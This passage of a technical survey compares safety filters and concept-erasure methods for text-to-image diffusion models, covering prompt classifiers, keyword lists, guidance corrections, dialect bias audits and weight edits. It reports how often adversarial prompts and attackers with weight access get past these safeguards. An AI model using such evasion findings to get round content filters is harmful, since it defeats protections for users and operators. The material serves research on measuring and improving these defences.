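This doesn't mean that DiffGuard is worse than the image checkers. Its recall of 0.95 is high, and part of its lead over 0.83 is probably real, because some image checkers cover few kinds of unsafe content. Stable Diffusion's own checker doesn't check for violence, so it would do badly on a set where most of the unsafe images aren't sexual. This part of DiffGuard's lead comes from broader coverage, and it would shrink on a test of sexual content alone.

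### Similar classifiers on other prompts

Similar text classifiers have performed less well in independent tests. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) tested a text classifier from Hugging Face, which may or may not be related to DiffGuard, on unsafe prompts from I2P and harmless image captions. Its average accuracy was about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. To catch 95% of the unsafe prompts, it would have had to refuse about 91% of the harmless captions. Microsoft's commercial service, Azure AI Content Safety, would have had to refuse 99% of them.

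Part of this failure comes from the test, which treats every I2P prompt as unsafe even though the text often contains nothing unsafe. Still, real people typed these prompts into an image generator. DiffGuard's low error rates come from sets where the wording separates safe and unsafe prompts more clearly, and they might not hold on I2P.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) examined wrong refusals more closely in *Not Safe for All*. They took 2,400 harmless image captions and 2,216 prompts from 14 categories of harm, all in standard American English, and used the language model GPT-5.4 to rewrite each one in five other varieties of English. One of the checkers they tested, NSFW-T, is built on DistilBERT, like the small DiffGuard, but different people trained it on different data.

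NSFW-T refused 15.6% of the harmless prompts when they were written in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, which many Mexican Americans speak. One harmless prompt described an unmade bed with an open laptop on the sheets. NSFW-T scored the standard version 0.07 and the African American version 0.69, which was high enough for a refusal. The refusal rate barely changed in Indian English and fell to 8.0% in Jamaican English.

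The checker seems to have associated particular dialect features with unsafe content, since unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain these results. When the researchers added random typing errors to the standard prompts, enough to shift their CLIP vectors as far as the dialect did, the rate of wrong refusals hardly changed. A language model wrote the dialect prompts and no native speakers checked them, so the exact rates may not hold for real speakers.

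The same study suggests that adding a small amount of dialect text to the training data can largely fix this. When DistilBERT was trained on standard English alone, its false positive rates for the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. When dialect texts made up 1% of the training data, the gap fell below 0.2 points. The study didn't test DiffGuard, whose developers warn only in general terms that it may be biased and may do poorly outside English or with irony and figurative language. DiffGuard's training texts come partly from the web, so they may already include enough dialect to avoid the problem. An operator could check for it by running the published dialect prompts through DiffGuard.

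### Why most refusals may be wrong

The effect of an error rate on users depends on how many prompts are unsafe in the first place. If π is the share of unsafe prompts, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f)

Suppose again that 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are unsafe. With the error rates from the SneakyPrompt test, DiffGuard would catch 962 unsafe prompts and refuse 3,861 harmless ones, so only one refusal in five would be right. El Khader and colleagues also report a worse result, with 13.3% false positives and 1.9% false negatives. At those rates, about one refusal in fourteen would be right.

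The table also includes the small model's rates on its developers' own data and the standard English results for two checkers from *Not Safe for All*. One of these, OpenAI's commercial Moderation API, wrongly refused 0.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 30% of harmful ones.

| Checker and test | Unsafe prompts caught, of 1,000 | Harmless prompts refused, of 99,000 | Refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
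| DiffGuard small, developers' own data | 980 | 1,861 | 34% |
| DiffGuard, SneakyPrompt set | 962 | 3,861 | 20% |
| DiffGuard, less favourable result | 981 | 13,167 | 7% |
| NSFW-T | 716 | 15,424 | 4% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 300 | 208 | 59% |

The rows come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the checkers. OpenAI's service, for example, follows its own policy, which may not cover all 14 categories of harm in the test. Still, the table suggests that OpenAI's service would rarely refuse a harmless prompt but would let most harmful ones through, while DiffGuard would stop nearly all harmful prompts, but most of the prompts it refused would be harmless.

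This result depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of prompts are unsafe. If 10% were unsafe, as they might be on a service with a reputation for explicit images, 73% of refusals would be correct at the SneakyPrompt rates. At 1%, DiffGuard would need a false positive rate below about 0.97% for half of its refusals to be correct, but its rate was 1.88% even on its developers' own data.

A false positive rate of 3.9% means about one wrong refusal in every 26 harmless prompts. People often try many versions of a prompt, and if the errors were independent, someone who entered 20 harmless prompts would have a 55% chance of at least one refusal. But the errors probably cluster around certain subjects, so a person who draws landscapes may never see a refusal, while an art teacher or a nurse may see them often.

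The harm from the 3,861 wrong refusals depends on what happens after a refusal. They are a nuisance if the user only has to rephrase the prompt. But an operator that closes accounts after a few refusals would punish many innocent people at the same error rate, so it would need someone to review the cases first.

Wrong refusals do the least harm when no user is waiting for an answer. *Persona-E$^2$* (2026), a project on how personality affects emotional reactions to texts, cleaned a dataset with the small DiffGuard model and a second classifier, discarding any text that either one flagged. This catches more unsafe texts than one classifier would alone, but it also discards the safe texts that either one wrongly flags. That is usually acceptable for a dataset because the developers can replace lost texts, although any group of texts that the classifiers wrongly flag will be underrepresented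 in what remains.

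## Checking or altering the model's own reading of the prompt

The prompt checkers Latent Guard, GuardT2I and InGuard work on the vectors from the image model's own text encoder, unlike DiffGuard. Other methods alter the vectors or the denoising steps, so that the user gets a safe picture rather than a refusal. A keyword list is a much simpler alternative to all of these methods.

### Keyword lists

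A keyword list blocks every prompt that contains a forbidden word. It takes almost no computation to run, and an operator can extend it in seconds. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) name Midjourney as one service that uses such a list. They also tested a list of 578 words and phrases on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so guessing would be right half the time. The list classified 80.5% of prompts correctly when the unsafe ones contained the listed expressions, but only 54.9% when the researchers replaced those expressions with synonyms.

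Lists also block harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues used their list to search for strings of letters, a method that finds "ass" in "glass". Matching whole words avoids this problem but misses many misspellings, and neither method can distinguish a nude figure from nude lipstick.

Keyword lists look much better in a later test. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (October 2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues published 6,432 prompts in 14 risk categories, including pornography, violence, drugs, logos and political figures. They tested several filters with Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating two images per prompt. A prompt counted as a failure if at least one risky image got through. To judge the images, they gave a small vision-language model a description of the risky element to look for, and it was right about 91.8% of the time.

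| Filter | Explicit pornography | Borderline pornography | Average of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 92.3% | 79.0% |
| Keyword list | 2.1% | 1.1% | 11.9% |
| NSFW-T (text classifier) | 1.3% | 7.3% | 24.7% |
| NSFW-I (image classifier) | 17.2% | 10.9% | 66.2% |
| Q16 (image classifier) | 83.4% | 83.7% | 51.0% |
| All four together | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.9% |

(Zhang and colleagues print an average of 17.0% for NSFW-T, but their 14 figures for it average 24.7%.)

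The keyword list had a large advantage because the researchers wrote it for this set of prompts, after finding that existing lists missed many of the risks. They had also used GPT-4o to make the prompts clearer, which probably added more words that a keyword list could match. An operator's list would have to work on vaguer prompts that its author had never seen. The scoring also put the image classifiers at a disadvantage, because they had to catch both images, while a text filter had to refuse only once.

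The main results include no harmless prompts, so they don't measure how often the filters would wrongly refuse one. A keyword list long enough to cover 14 kinds of risk could cause many wrong refusals. One set of adversarial prompts often got past the keyword list but did poorly against the other text filter, NSFW-T, while adversarial prompts written by language models often got past NSFW-T.

### Latent Guard

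Latent Guard also uses a list, but compares meanings instead of letters. The image model's own text encoder first encodes the prompt and every concept on the list. A small trained layer then turns each prompt and concept into a pair of vectors that should be close together if the prompt contains the concept.

The layer uses cross-attention, as the denoiser does, with queries from the concept and keys and values from the prompt. For the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", the attention should fall mostly on "murdered". The same prompt therefore gets a different vector for each concept on the list.

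To train the layer, Liu and colleagues had a language model write unsafe prompts around 578 concepts. The language model then rewrote each one as a safe prompt with as few changes as possible, so that "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". Training pulls a concept's vector h_c towards the vector h_u of its unsafe prompt and pushes it away from the others. With one matching prompt, a contrastive loss of this kind usually has the form

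loss = −log [ exp(sim(h_c, h_u)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(h_c, h)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum covers the matching prompt and all the others in the batch, including the safe rewrites. Without the safe rewrites, the layer could hardly recognise synonyms, presumably because it could match a prompt to a concept by the man in the scene as well as by the murder.

The decision rule is to refuse the prompt if its cosine distance to any listed concept is below a threshold γ. The operator can add a concept by computing its vector, without retraining. Liu and colleagues checked this with 145 concepts that the layer had never seen, and accuracy barely changed:

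| Unsafe prompts contain | Trained concepts | New concepts |
|---|---|---|
| The listed expression | 86.8% | 86.7% |
| A synonym | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| An adversarial replacement | 82.9% | 81.9% |

Accuracy was lower on prompts from other sources, at 79.4% on the data from *Unsafe Diffusion* and 70.1% on I2P prompts mixed with harmless captions. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose a new threshold for each dataset. The list of concepts clearly contributes to accuracy, which fell from 79.4% to 60.0% on the *Unsafe Diffusion* data when the researchers deleted half of the concepts.

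If the list of concepts is too broad, the check blocks harmless prompts. The list includes "alcoholic", and one example of an unsafe prompt describes a woman slumped in a chair with an empty bottle. An operator that wants to stop only sexual images would need a much narrower list. The check takes about one millisecond for 578 concepts.

### GuardT2I

An adversarial prompt may look harmless or meaningless to a person even though its vectors lead the denoiser to produce a sexual picture. GuardT2I (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) translates the vectors back into words and checks whether the result still resembles the prompt.

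The translator is a language model with added cross-attention layers that take in the prompt's vectors. Yang and colleagues trained it on 10 million image captions. For each caption, they computed the vectors e with the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained the translator to reproduce the caption's tokens y one at a time:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, e)

This requires no safety labels or adversarial prompts, but some captions must be sexual so that the translator learns the words for the content it should reveal.

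GuardT2I then refuses a prompt if its translation contains one of 25 forbidden words, or if a sentence-comparison model gives the translation and the prompt too low a similarity score. A caption about bread and pastries on a plate was almost unchanged in translation and scored 0.99, while several adversarial prompts scored 0.10 or less.

Almost all of GuardT2I's performance comes from the similarity check. Yang and colleagues measured how often each part scores a random adversarial prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. Averaged over four sets, the word list reached 59.65% and the similarity check 94.60%. But an openly explicit prompt should translate faithfully and pass the similarity check, so only the 25-word list could stop it. GuardT2I is therefore better suited to disguised requests than to plain ones, and an operator would probably want to add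 an ordinary prompt checker.

With the threshold set to refuse 5% of harmless prompts, adversarial prompts succeeded 11.68% of the time on average, and the sexual prompts in I2P 26.4% of the time. Catching 95% of unsafe prompts would mean refusing 19.26% of harmless ones on average, and between 0.35% and 41.67% depending on the prompt set. OpenAI's moderation service did worse in the same comparison, at 27.55%. Yang and colleagues describe the effect on normal use as small, but a service that refused one in five harmless prompts would lose many of its users.

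GuardT2I also sometimes refuses harmless prompts with rare technical terms, which the translator fails to reproduce. The researchers consider this less harmful because the image model can't draw such things well either. The problem may be wider, because their harmless examples are plain captions like those in the training data, while many real prompts list artists, lenses and styles, which probably translate less faithfully.

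Yang and colleagues also tested GuardT2I against attackers who know exactly how it works. At most 16% of these attacks succeeded, or 24% with twice as much computation. To pass the similarity check, a prompt has to resemble its own translation, which makes it harder to hide the prompt's meaning. The check takes 0.059 seconds and can run while the image model is working, so the user doesn't wait longer.

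### InGuard's three grades

Both of these checkers either accept a prompt or refuse it. InGuard, a system from Alibaba (Wang, Li and colleagues, *InGuard*, September 2026), adds a middle grade for risky prompts, which it repairs. It blocks unsafe prompts and leaves benign ones alone.

InGuard's classifier averages the prompt's token vectors and passes the result through a small network, which rates sexual content and gore from 0 to 5. It also identifies five protected cartoon characters. On the sexual scale, ordinary swimwear is level 2, lingerie level 3 and full nudity level 5. InGuard blocks level 5 and repairs levels 3 and 4. A detector then examines an estimate of the finished picture about halfway through the denoising and can stop the process there. Stopping saves at least half of the denoising steps for a picture that an image checker would otherwise reject at the end.

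Wang and colleagues trained and tested InGuard's classifier on prompts that a vision-language model had written from real pictures and another model had labeled. For five recent image models, it assigned the correct level of sexual content to 93.0% to 93.8% of prompts. A separate text classifier with more than ten times as many parameters reached 90.7%. InGuard's classifier can be so small because these image models already contain large language models as text encoders. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only CLIP as its text encoder, so the advantage might be smaller there.

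The whole InGuard system gave a safe result for 97.9% to 98.8% of requests, about the same as a text classifier combined with an image checker. These figures count refusals as safe. InGuard refused or noticeably changed fewer harmless requests, 2.6% to 4.5% compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for the classifier and image checker.

However, a request counted as harmless here only if both the prompt and the unprotected picture were safe, so these figures leave out cases such as a request for a lingerie advertisement that would have produced an acceptable picture. Among all requests whose unprotected picture was safe, the classifier marked 35% to 47% as risky or unsafe. That share would be much lower on an ordinary service, since about half of all requests in this test produced an unsafe picture without protection. But it still shows that many people whose requests fall in the middle grade depend on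 a good repair.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

The best-known repair method is Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues published in 2023. It doesn't classify the prompt at all. At every denoising step, the denoiser makes a third prediction besides those for the prompt c and the empty prompt ∅. This one is for a fixed text u that lists unwanted things such as nudity and violence. The software then subtracts the direction in which u would push the picture:

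ε̃ = ε_θ(zₜ, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(zₜ, c) − ε_θ(zₜ, ∅) − μ · (ε_θ(zₜ, u) − ε_θ(zₜ, ∅))]

The weight μ differs from one point of the latent to the next. In the released code, it is

μ = min(1, s_S · |ε_θ(zₜ, c) − ε_θ(zₜ, u)|) if ε_θ(zₜ, c) − ε_θ(zₜ, u) < λ, and otherwise 0

The threshold λ limits the correction to points where the prompt seems to be heading towards the unwanted content. SLD comes in four strengths. The stronger ones start earlier, correct more points and add more of the previous corrections to the current one, which is called momentum:

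| Setting | Steps before the correction starts | Threshold λ | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Max | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The scale s_S also rises, from 1,000 at medium to 2,000 at strong and 5,000 at max.

In the earlier example, the denoiser predicts 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it, so ordinary guidance gives 0.40. If the prediction for the unsafe text is 0.12, the difference between prompt and unsafe text is 0.02. This is above the medium threshold, so the medium setting leaves the value at 0.40. The strong setting lowers it to 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.04 − 0.02) = 0.25, ignoring momentum. The early steps largely determine a picture's composition, so the weak setting mostly changes details, while max can change the whole scene.

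SLD removes only part of the nudity. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) reports counts of exposed body parts in pictures generated from the I2P prompts. The strong setting reduced the total, excluding feet, bellies and armpits, from 369 to 203. Detections of female breasts fell from 196 to 65, but detections of male breasts rose from 47 to 54. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial prompts still succeeded in 72.36% of cases with the medium setting and 64.73% with the strong one.

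SLD also applies its correction to harmless prompts. In Ahn and Jung's test on everyday captions, the strong setting worsened FID from 16.57 to 31.38 and the CLIP score from 26.46 to 24.61, a large loss for a method that leaves more than half of the detections in place.

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, trace this kind of trade-off to corrections with a fixed weight, which distort pictures that contain nothing unwanted and are still too weak against adversarial prompts. Their own method estimates at each step how strongly the unwanted concept is present. It does so by checking whether the denoiser's prediction for the prompt is closer to the one for the concept or to the one for the empty prompt. If the estimate, CP, is below a limit τ, the prediction for the prompt stays as it is. Otherwise the method subtracts the concept's direction Δε with a weight that grows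 with the excess:

weight = (CP − τ) / (k · ‖Δε‖²)

Here k is a constant that the developer chooses. SLD's threshold λ has a similar purpose, but SLD applies it to individual numbers in the latent and keeps no estimate for the whole image.

### Distorting Embedding Space

Ahn and Jung's method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES), retrains the text encoder to give unsafe prompts the vectors of harmless ones. It leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged. They trained the encoder on 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from the sexual category of Latent Guard's data.

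DES first chooses a target for each unsafe prompt. It searches the safe prompts for the one whose vector s* is least similar to the unsafe vector. Even these vectors turned out to have some similarity to the vector n for "nudity", so DES subtracts that direction as well:

t = s* − α · n/‖n‖

The constant α is 200. Training then combines three losses, all based on cosine similarity. L_u moves each unsafe vector towards its target t, L_s keeps safe vectors where they were, and L_n gives the word "nudity" the same vector as an empty prompt:

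loss = 0.3 · L_s + 0.7 · (L_u + L_n)

The training takes 90 seconds, and the new encoder runs as fast as the old one.

The I2P results are far better than SLD's. Total detections fell from 851 to 16, and 15 of those were feet, bellies or armpits. Adversarial prompts from four sets succeeded 0.52% of the time on average, compared with 78.04% for the unmodified model. On FLUX.1, which has more than one text encoder, the rate was 8.86%. The most successful attack with full access to the edited model reached 18.31%. In the four-set test, Latent Guard missed 27.90% of the prompts and GuardT2I missed 5.86%. These are shares of prompts accepted rather than nude pictures produced, so they probably make the two checkers look somewhat worse.

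DES preserves little of what the user asked for in an unsafe prompt. It deliberately maps each unsafe prompt to the least similar safe one, and one of Ahn and Jung's examples produced a painting of a fox. For someone trying to make pornography, this works like a refusal. If DES wrongly treats a prompt as unsafe, the user gets an unrelated picture and no explanation.

DES seems to have little effect on most harmless prompts. On everyday captions, the CLIP score fell from 26.46 to 25.52, and FID improved slightly, from 16.57 to 15.44. But DES protects safe prompts less firmly the closer they are to "nudity". Ahn and Jung designed the loss this way because holding such prompts in place would interfere with moving the unsafe ones. Among safe prompts, requests for swimwear, breastfeeding or classical sculpture are therefore the most likely to change, and a test on everyday captions would barely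 show this.

### InGuard's repair of risky prompts

InGuard tries to change only the words that make a prompt risky. For sexual prompts, it uses the vectors of 13 terms, such as "full frontal nudity", which together span a subspace of unwanted meanings. If C is the matrix with these vectors as its columns, then

P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

projects any vector onto that subspace, and I − P removes the unwanted part.

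To find the risky words, the software replaces one token at a time, encodes the prompt again and measures how much of the result lies outside the subspace. It divides this length by the average for the other tokens to get a ratio r. A ratio above 1 means that the prompt moves away from the unwanted meanings when that token is missing, so the token probably contributed to them. The software then mixes the token's original vector p with a cleaned version p̂:

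p̃ = (1 − γ) · p + γ · p̂, where γ = σ((r − 1 − a)/T)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant a sets where the change begins, and T sets how abrupt it is. With a = 0.01 and T = 0.02, for example, a token with a ratio of 1.05 would get 88% of the cleaned vector. SAFREE, an older method, either replaces a token's vector completely or leaves it unchanged, so a tiny difference in the ratio can determine which happens.

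The repair made 29.9% to 67.6% of unsafe pictures safe, depending on the image model, compared with 21.4% to 58.2% for SAFREE. These rates cover sexual content, gore and cartoon characters together. Because the repair fails for at least 32% of unsafe pictures, InGuard also needs the detector halfway through the denoising. The repair changed the meaning of 1.2% to 7.5% of the harmless prompts that the classifier had wrongly sent to it. Other harmless prompts skip the repair, an advantage over SLD.

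### PromptGuard and the dialect audit

PromptGuard attaches a soft prompt to the vectors of every user prompt, and the denoiser receives both. A soft prompt is a series of vectors that developers optimise directly instead of deriving them from words. Like SLD, PromptGuard treats harmless and unsafe prompts alike, so it relies on the added vectors having an effect only when the prompt is unsafe.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim and colleagues, August 2026) audits how safety measures treat English dialects. The harmful prompts came from T2I-RiskyPrompt. Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with and without PromptGuard or SLD, to generate pictures for each prompt in standard American English and its five dialect versions. Each pair of standard and dialect prompts used the same random start. They counted a harmless picture as over-censored if the safety measure lowered its CLIP similarity to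 the standard prompt by more than 0.1.

| Harmless prompts in | Over-censored by PromptGuard | Over-censored by SLD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 20.2% | 1.0% |
| African American English | 43.6% | 0.6% |
| Chicano English | 49.8% | 0.4% |
| Singaporean English | 42.1% | 0.9% |
| Indian English | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Jamaican English | 47.2% | 0.7% |

PromptGuard disrupted a fifth of harmless pictures even in standard English, and about twice as many in every dialect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure is crude, because a change of style or layout can also lower the score. But there is no obvious reason why such changes would be more common in dialect. Without any safeguard, the image model produced about the same amount of harmful content for all varieties, so there was no reason to treat the dialect prompts more cautiously.

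SLD is robust to dialect, as Kim and colleagues conclude, but partly because it removes so little harmful content. Of the harmful pictures from standard English prompts, 77% to 85% were still harmful with SLD according to one image classifier, and 61% to 66% according to another. With PromptGuard, the shares were 7% to 8% and 12% to 14%. PromptGuard is much more effective but does much more damage, and no measure in the audit is both strong and works equally well across dialects.

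Dialect affected the text filters differently. Latent Guard caught 37.3% of harmful prompts in standard English and 52.4% in African American English. Refusing a harmful prompt is correct, so the low rate in standard English looks like the bigger failure, although Kim and colleagues describe the higher rate in dialect as over-flagging. The increase in wrong refusals is a real problem, with the rate rising from 3.8% in standard English to 8.1% in African American English and 8.6% in Singaporean English. But random typing errors had nearly as large an effect, so Latent Guard seems to react mostly to unusual spelling. OpenAI's moderation service caught fewer harmful prompts in dialect, with rates of 30.0% in standard English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. It also caught fewer in Bavarian than in standard German.

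The explanation for PromptGuard's results is less clear. Kim and colleagues attribute them to the same bias that affects text filters. But NSFW-T, the filter with the largest bias, treated Indian English like standard English and refused fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English, while PromptGuard did badly in both. PromptGuard's soft prompt may fail whenever the prompt's vectors are unfamiliar, in which case it would do similarly badly on misspelled standard English. The typing-error test in the main results covers only the text filters, so it doesn't show whether this is the cause.

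Adding dialect examples to the training data largely solved the problem for a text classifier, but that fix doesn't apply to methods that depend on CLIP's vectors. For those methods, Kim and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, bringing the vectors of dialect prompts closer to those of their standard versions before any safety measure acts. This might help several measures at once.

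## Concept erasure by editing the model's weights

Concept erasure changes the model itself, so it needs no prompt checker and no correction during denoising. The older, far more expensive alternative is to train a new model on data without sexual pictures.

### Training a new model on filtered data

Stability AI took the expensive approach of training on filtered data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. The developers filtered the images with LAION's detector, using a strict threshold of 0.1 for the estimated probability that an image is unsafe. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists 200,000 hours of training on A100 graphics processors, but the figure appears under a heading for version 1, so it may not be exact for version 2.

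The strict filter also removed many harmless pictures. Stability AI acknowledges in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter drastically reduced the number of people in the data and that users had to work harder to generate people. Version 2.1 followed within weeks, with a looser filter. The developers made it by training version 2.0 further. According to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* page, they kept the filter's threshold at 0.1 for 55,000 steps and then raised it to 0.98 for another 155,000. At 0.98, the filter removes only pictures that the detector considers almost certainly unsafe.

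Both versions still produce a lot of nudity. On the I2P prompts, Han and Li count 810 exposed body parts for version 1.4 and 485 for version 2.1, a reduction of 40%. *RealEra* (2024) reports a smaller reduction of 21%, from 743 to 586. The more strictly filtered version 2.0 did somewhat better. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) found exposed body parts in 417 images from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4. The filter may not account for all of these reductions, because version 2 also has a new text encoder, which may interpret the I2P prompts differently.

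A filter would have to be nearly perfect to do much better. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Redmiles and Troncoso, 2025) tested filtering with a harmless stand-in concept. The detectors missed some of the pictures, and a model trained on the filtered data could still generate the concept after a few more attempts than usual. Filtering also made the model worse at related harmless subjects. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of GLIDE, an early OpenAI model, removed every picture with a person in it. Few users would accept that restriction in a general image generator.

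ESD, which edits the weights of version 1.4, left far less nudity than filtering in all three tests, with counts of 133, 123 and 134. One run takes about 40 minutes.

### ESD trains the model away from a word

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues published ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) in March 2023. It fine-tunes the denoiser, meaning it trains the existing network a little further, and needs only a word such as "nudity" as input.

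ESD uses two copies of the denoiser, one frozen and one that learns. In each step, the learning copy partly denoises a random latent for the prompt "nudity". The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the prompt c and once with the empty prompt ∅. The software combines the two predictions into a target:

target = ε*(zₜ, ∅) − η · (ε*(zₜ, c) − ε*(zₜ, ∅))

Here ε* is the frozen copy's prediction and η sets the strength. Training adjusts the learning copy so that its own prediction for "nudity" comes closer to the target:

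loss = ‖ε_θ(zₜ, c) − target‖²

Classifier-free guidance multiplies the difference in brackets and adds it. ESD subtracts it instead, so the model learns to move away from nudity when the prompt is "nudity". In the earlier example, the denoiser predicted 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it. With η = 1, the target is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. Once the model has learned this target, and if its prediction for the empty prompt is still 0.10, ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 gives 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.06 − 0.10) = −0.20 instead of the original 0.40. Guidance then amplifies the erasure.

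Gandikota and colleagues derive the target from a statement about probabilities. They want the new model to produce a picture x with a probability of

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

where P_old(c | x) is the probability, according to the old model, that the picture shows the concept. Take two pictures that the old model would draw equally often, one with a 90% probability of showing nudity and one with a 1% probability. With η = 1, the new model should draw the first picture 90 times less often than the second. With η = 3, the factor is 90³, or 729,000.

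A high η therefore erases more thoroughly, but it also damages unrelated pictures. The researchers measured the damage by erasing nudity, generating pictures of ten kinds of objects, such as churches and golf balls, and checking how often an image classifier still recognised them:

| Strength η | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

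The choice of layers to edit matters as much as the strength of the edit. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the denoiser, and ESD-u changes only the other layers. The researchers recommend ESD-x for erasing a named artist's style, because the edit takes effect mainly when the name is in the prompt and leaves similar painters' styles alone. They recommend ESD-u for nudity, because many prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it. *RealEra* reports counts that support using ESD-u for nudity, with 315 exposed body parts left after ESD-x and 123 after ESD-u.

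ESD-u damages other concepts more than ESD-x does, so *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) uses ESD-x as its standard version. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase one object at a time, the classifier's accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2% on average. After they erased "French horn", it fell to 49.4%. Erasure could also be superficial. After they erased "church", the edited model stopped putting crosses on churches, but the classifier still recognised 54.2% of the images as churches.

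Part of the damage comes from the loss, which has a term only for the erased concept, so training does nothing to preserve related concepts. *CRCE* (2025) tries to correct this weakness.

Users with access to the weights can circumvent ESD's erasure, contrary to its developers' claim. In tests from 2026, an attack called CCE got nudity from ESD in 53% of cases, compared with 57% for the unmodified model. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) found that later fine-tuning for other purposes can also weaken the erasure. ESD is now mainly a baseline for newer methods, although several of them still use its loss.

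### UCE calculates the new weights directly

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaced the training with a single calculation that takes less than a minute. Its method, UCE, changes the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. It needs a list of concepts to erase, each with a replacement, and a list of concepts to keep. For nudity, the replacement is the empty prompt.

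Let W₀ be one of the old matrices and W the new one. For each concept vector cᵢ on the erasure list, W should give the output vᵢ* that W₀ gives for the replacement. For each concept vector cⱼ on the keep list, W should give the same output as before. UCE chooses the W with the smallest total squared error:

error = Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σⱼ ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in one step:

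W = (Σᵢ vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W₀ cⱼ cⱼᵀ) · (Σᵢ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

A small example shows both how well this works and what can go wrong. Suppose that concept vectors have only two numbers instead of 768, and that W₀ is the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. The vector for "nudity" is (1, 0), its replacement is (0, 1), and "person", at (0.6, 0.8), is on the keep list. With semicolons between the rows of each matrix, the formula gives

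W = [0.36 0.48; 1.48 0.64] · [1.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64]⁻¹ = [0 0.75; 1 0.25]

The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) exactly where it was, so the edit looks perfect for both listed concepts. But suppose that "swimsuit" is at (0.8, 0.6) and on neither list. Its new output is

(0 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6) = (0.45, 0.95)

The edit moves "swimsuit" a long way, even though its vector is very close to that of "person" (cosine similarity 0.96). The vector for "swimsuit", (0.8, 0.6), equals 0.35 times "nudity" plus 0.75 times "person". Because the edit is linear, "swimsuit" gets 35% of the shift that "nudity" gets.

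Adding "swimsuit" to the keep list helps only partly, because the matrix can fit only two of the three concepts exactly. The best compromise puts "swimsuit" at (0.59, 0.81), closer to its old position, but moves "person" from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.76, 0.64).

Real vectors have 768 numbers, so a real edit can satisfy many more concepts at once. But the formula fails when the lists are short, because the second matrix has no inverse unless they contain at least 768 independent vectors. Software therefore usually adds a third term, λ‖W − W₀‖², which makes the matrix invertible and keeps the weights close to their old values. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which extends UCE by making the edited matrix sparse, includes this term in its description of the method.

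UCE barely harms unrelated concepts unless the list of concepts to erase is very long. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase one object at a time, without listing any concepts to preserve, accuracy on the other nine objects rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. Erasing nudity lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions only from 31.32 to 31.26. Erasing 100 artists while preserving 900 others lowered the CLIP score only to 30.08, but erasing 500 lowered it to 21.06 and worsened FID from 14.49 to 72.40.

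In its developers' own test, UCE reduced nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. Like ESD-x, UCE edits only the layers that take in the prompt. The edit targets particular words, so a prompt that leads to nudity through other words may get past it.

UCE also seems to transfer poorly to other kinds of image generators. On the non-diffusion generator in *ScaleErasure*, UCE lowered the number of exposed body parts from 1,042 to 646, but almost all of that reduction was in armpits, which fell from 485 to 104. Excluding feet, bellies and armpits, the count rose from 331 to 358 with UCE, while ESD-u reduced it to 91.

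### What later methods added

RECE, from 2024, tries to erase what UCE missed. After a UCE-style edit, it calculates a vector that still produces the erased concept in the edited model, then erases that vector as well. It repeats these two steps a few times; *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses three rounds. Each step is again a direct calculation, so the procedure takes less than a minute. Han and Li count 92 exposed body parts after RECE and 133 after ESD. But each round adds another vector to the erasure list, and the example above suggests that this should also move more of the harmless concepts.

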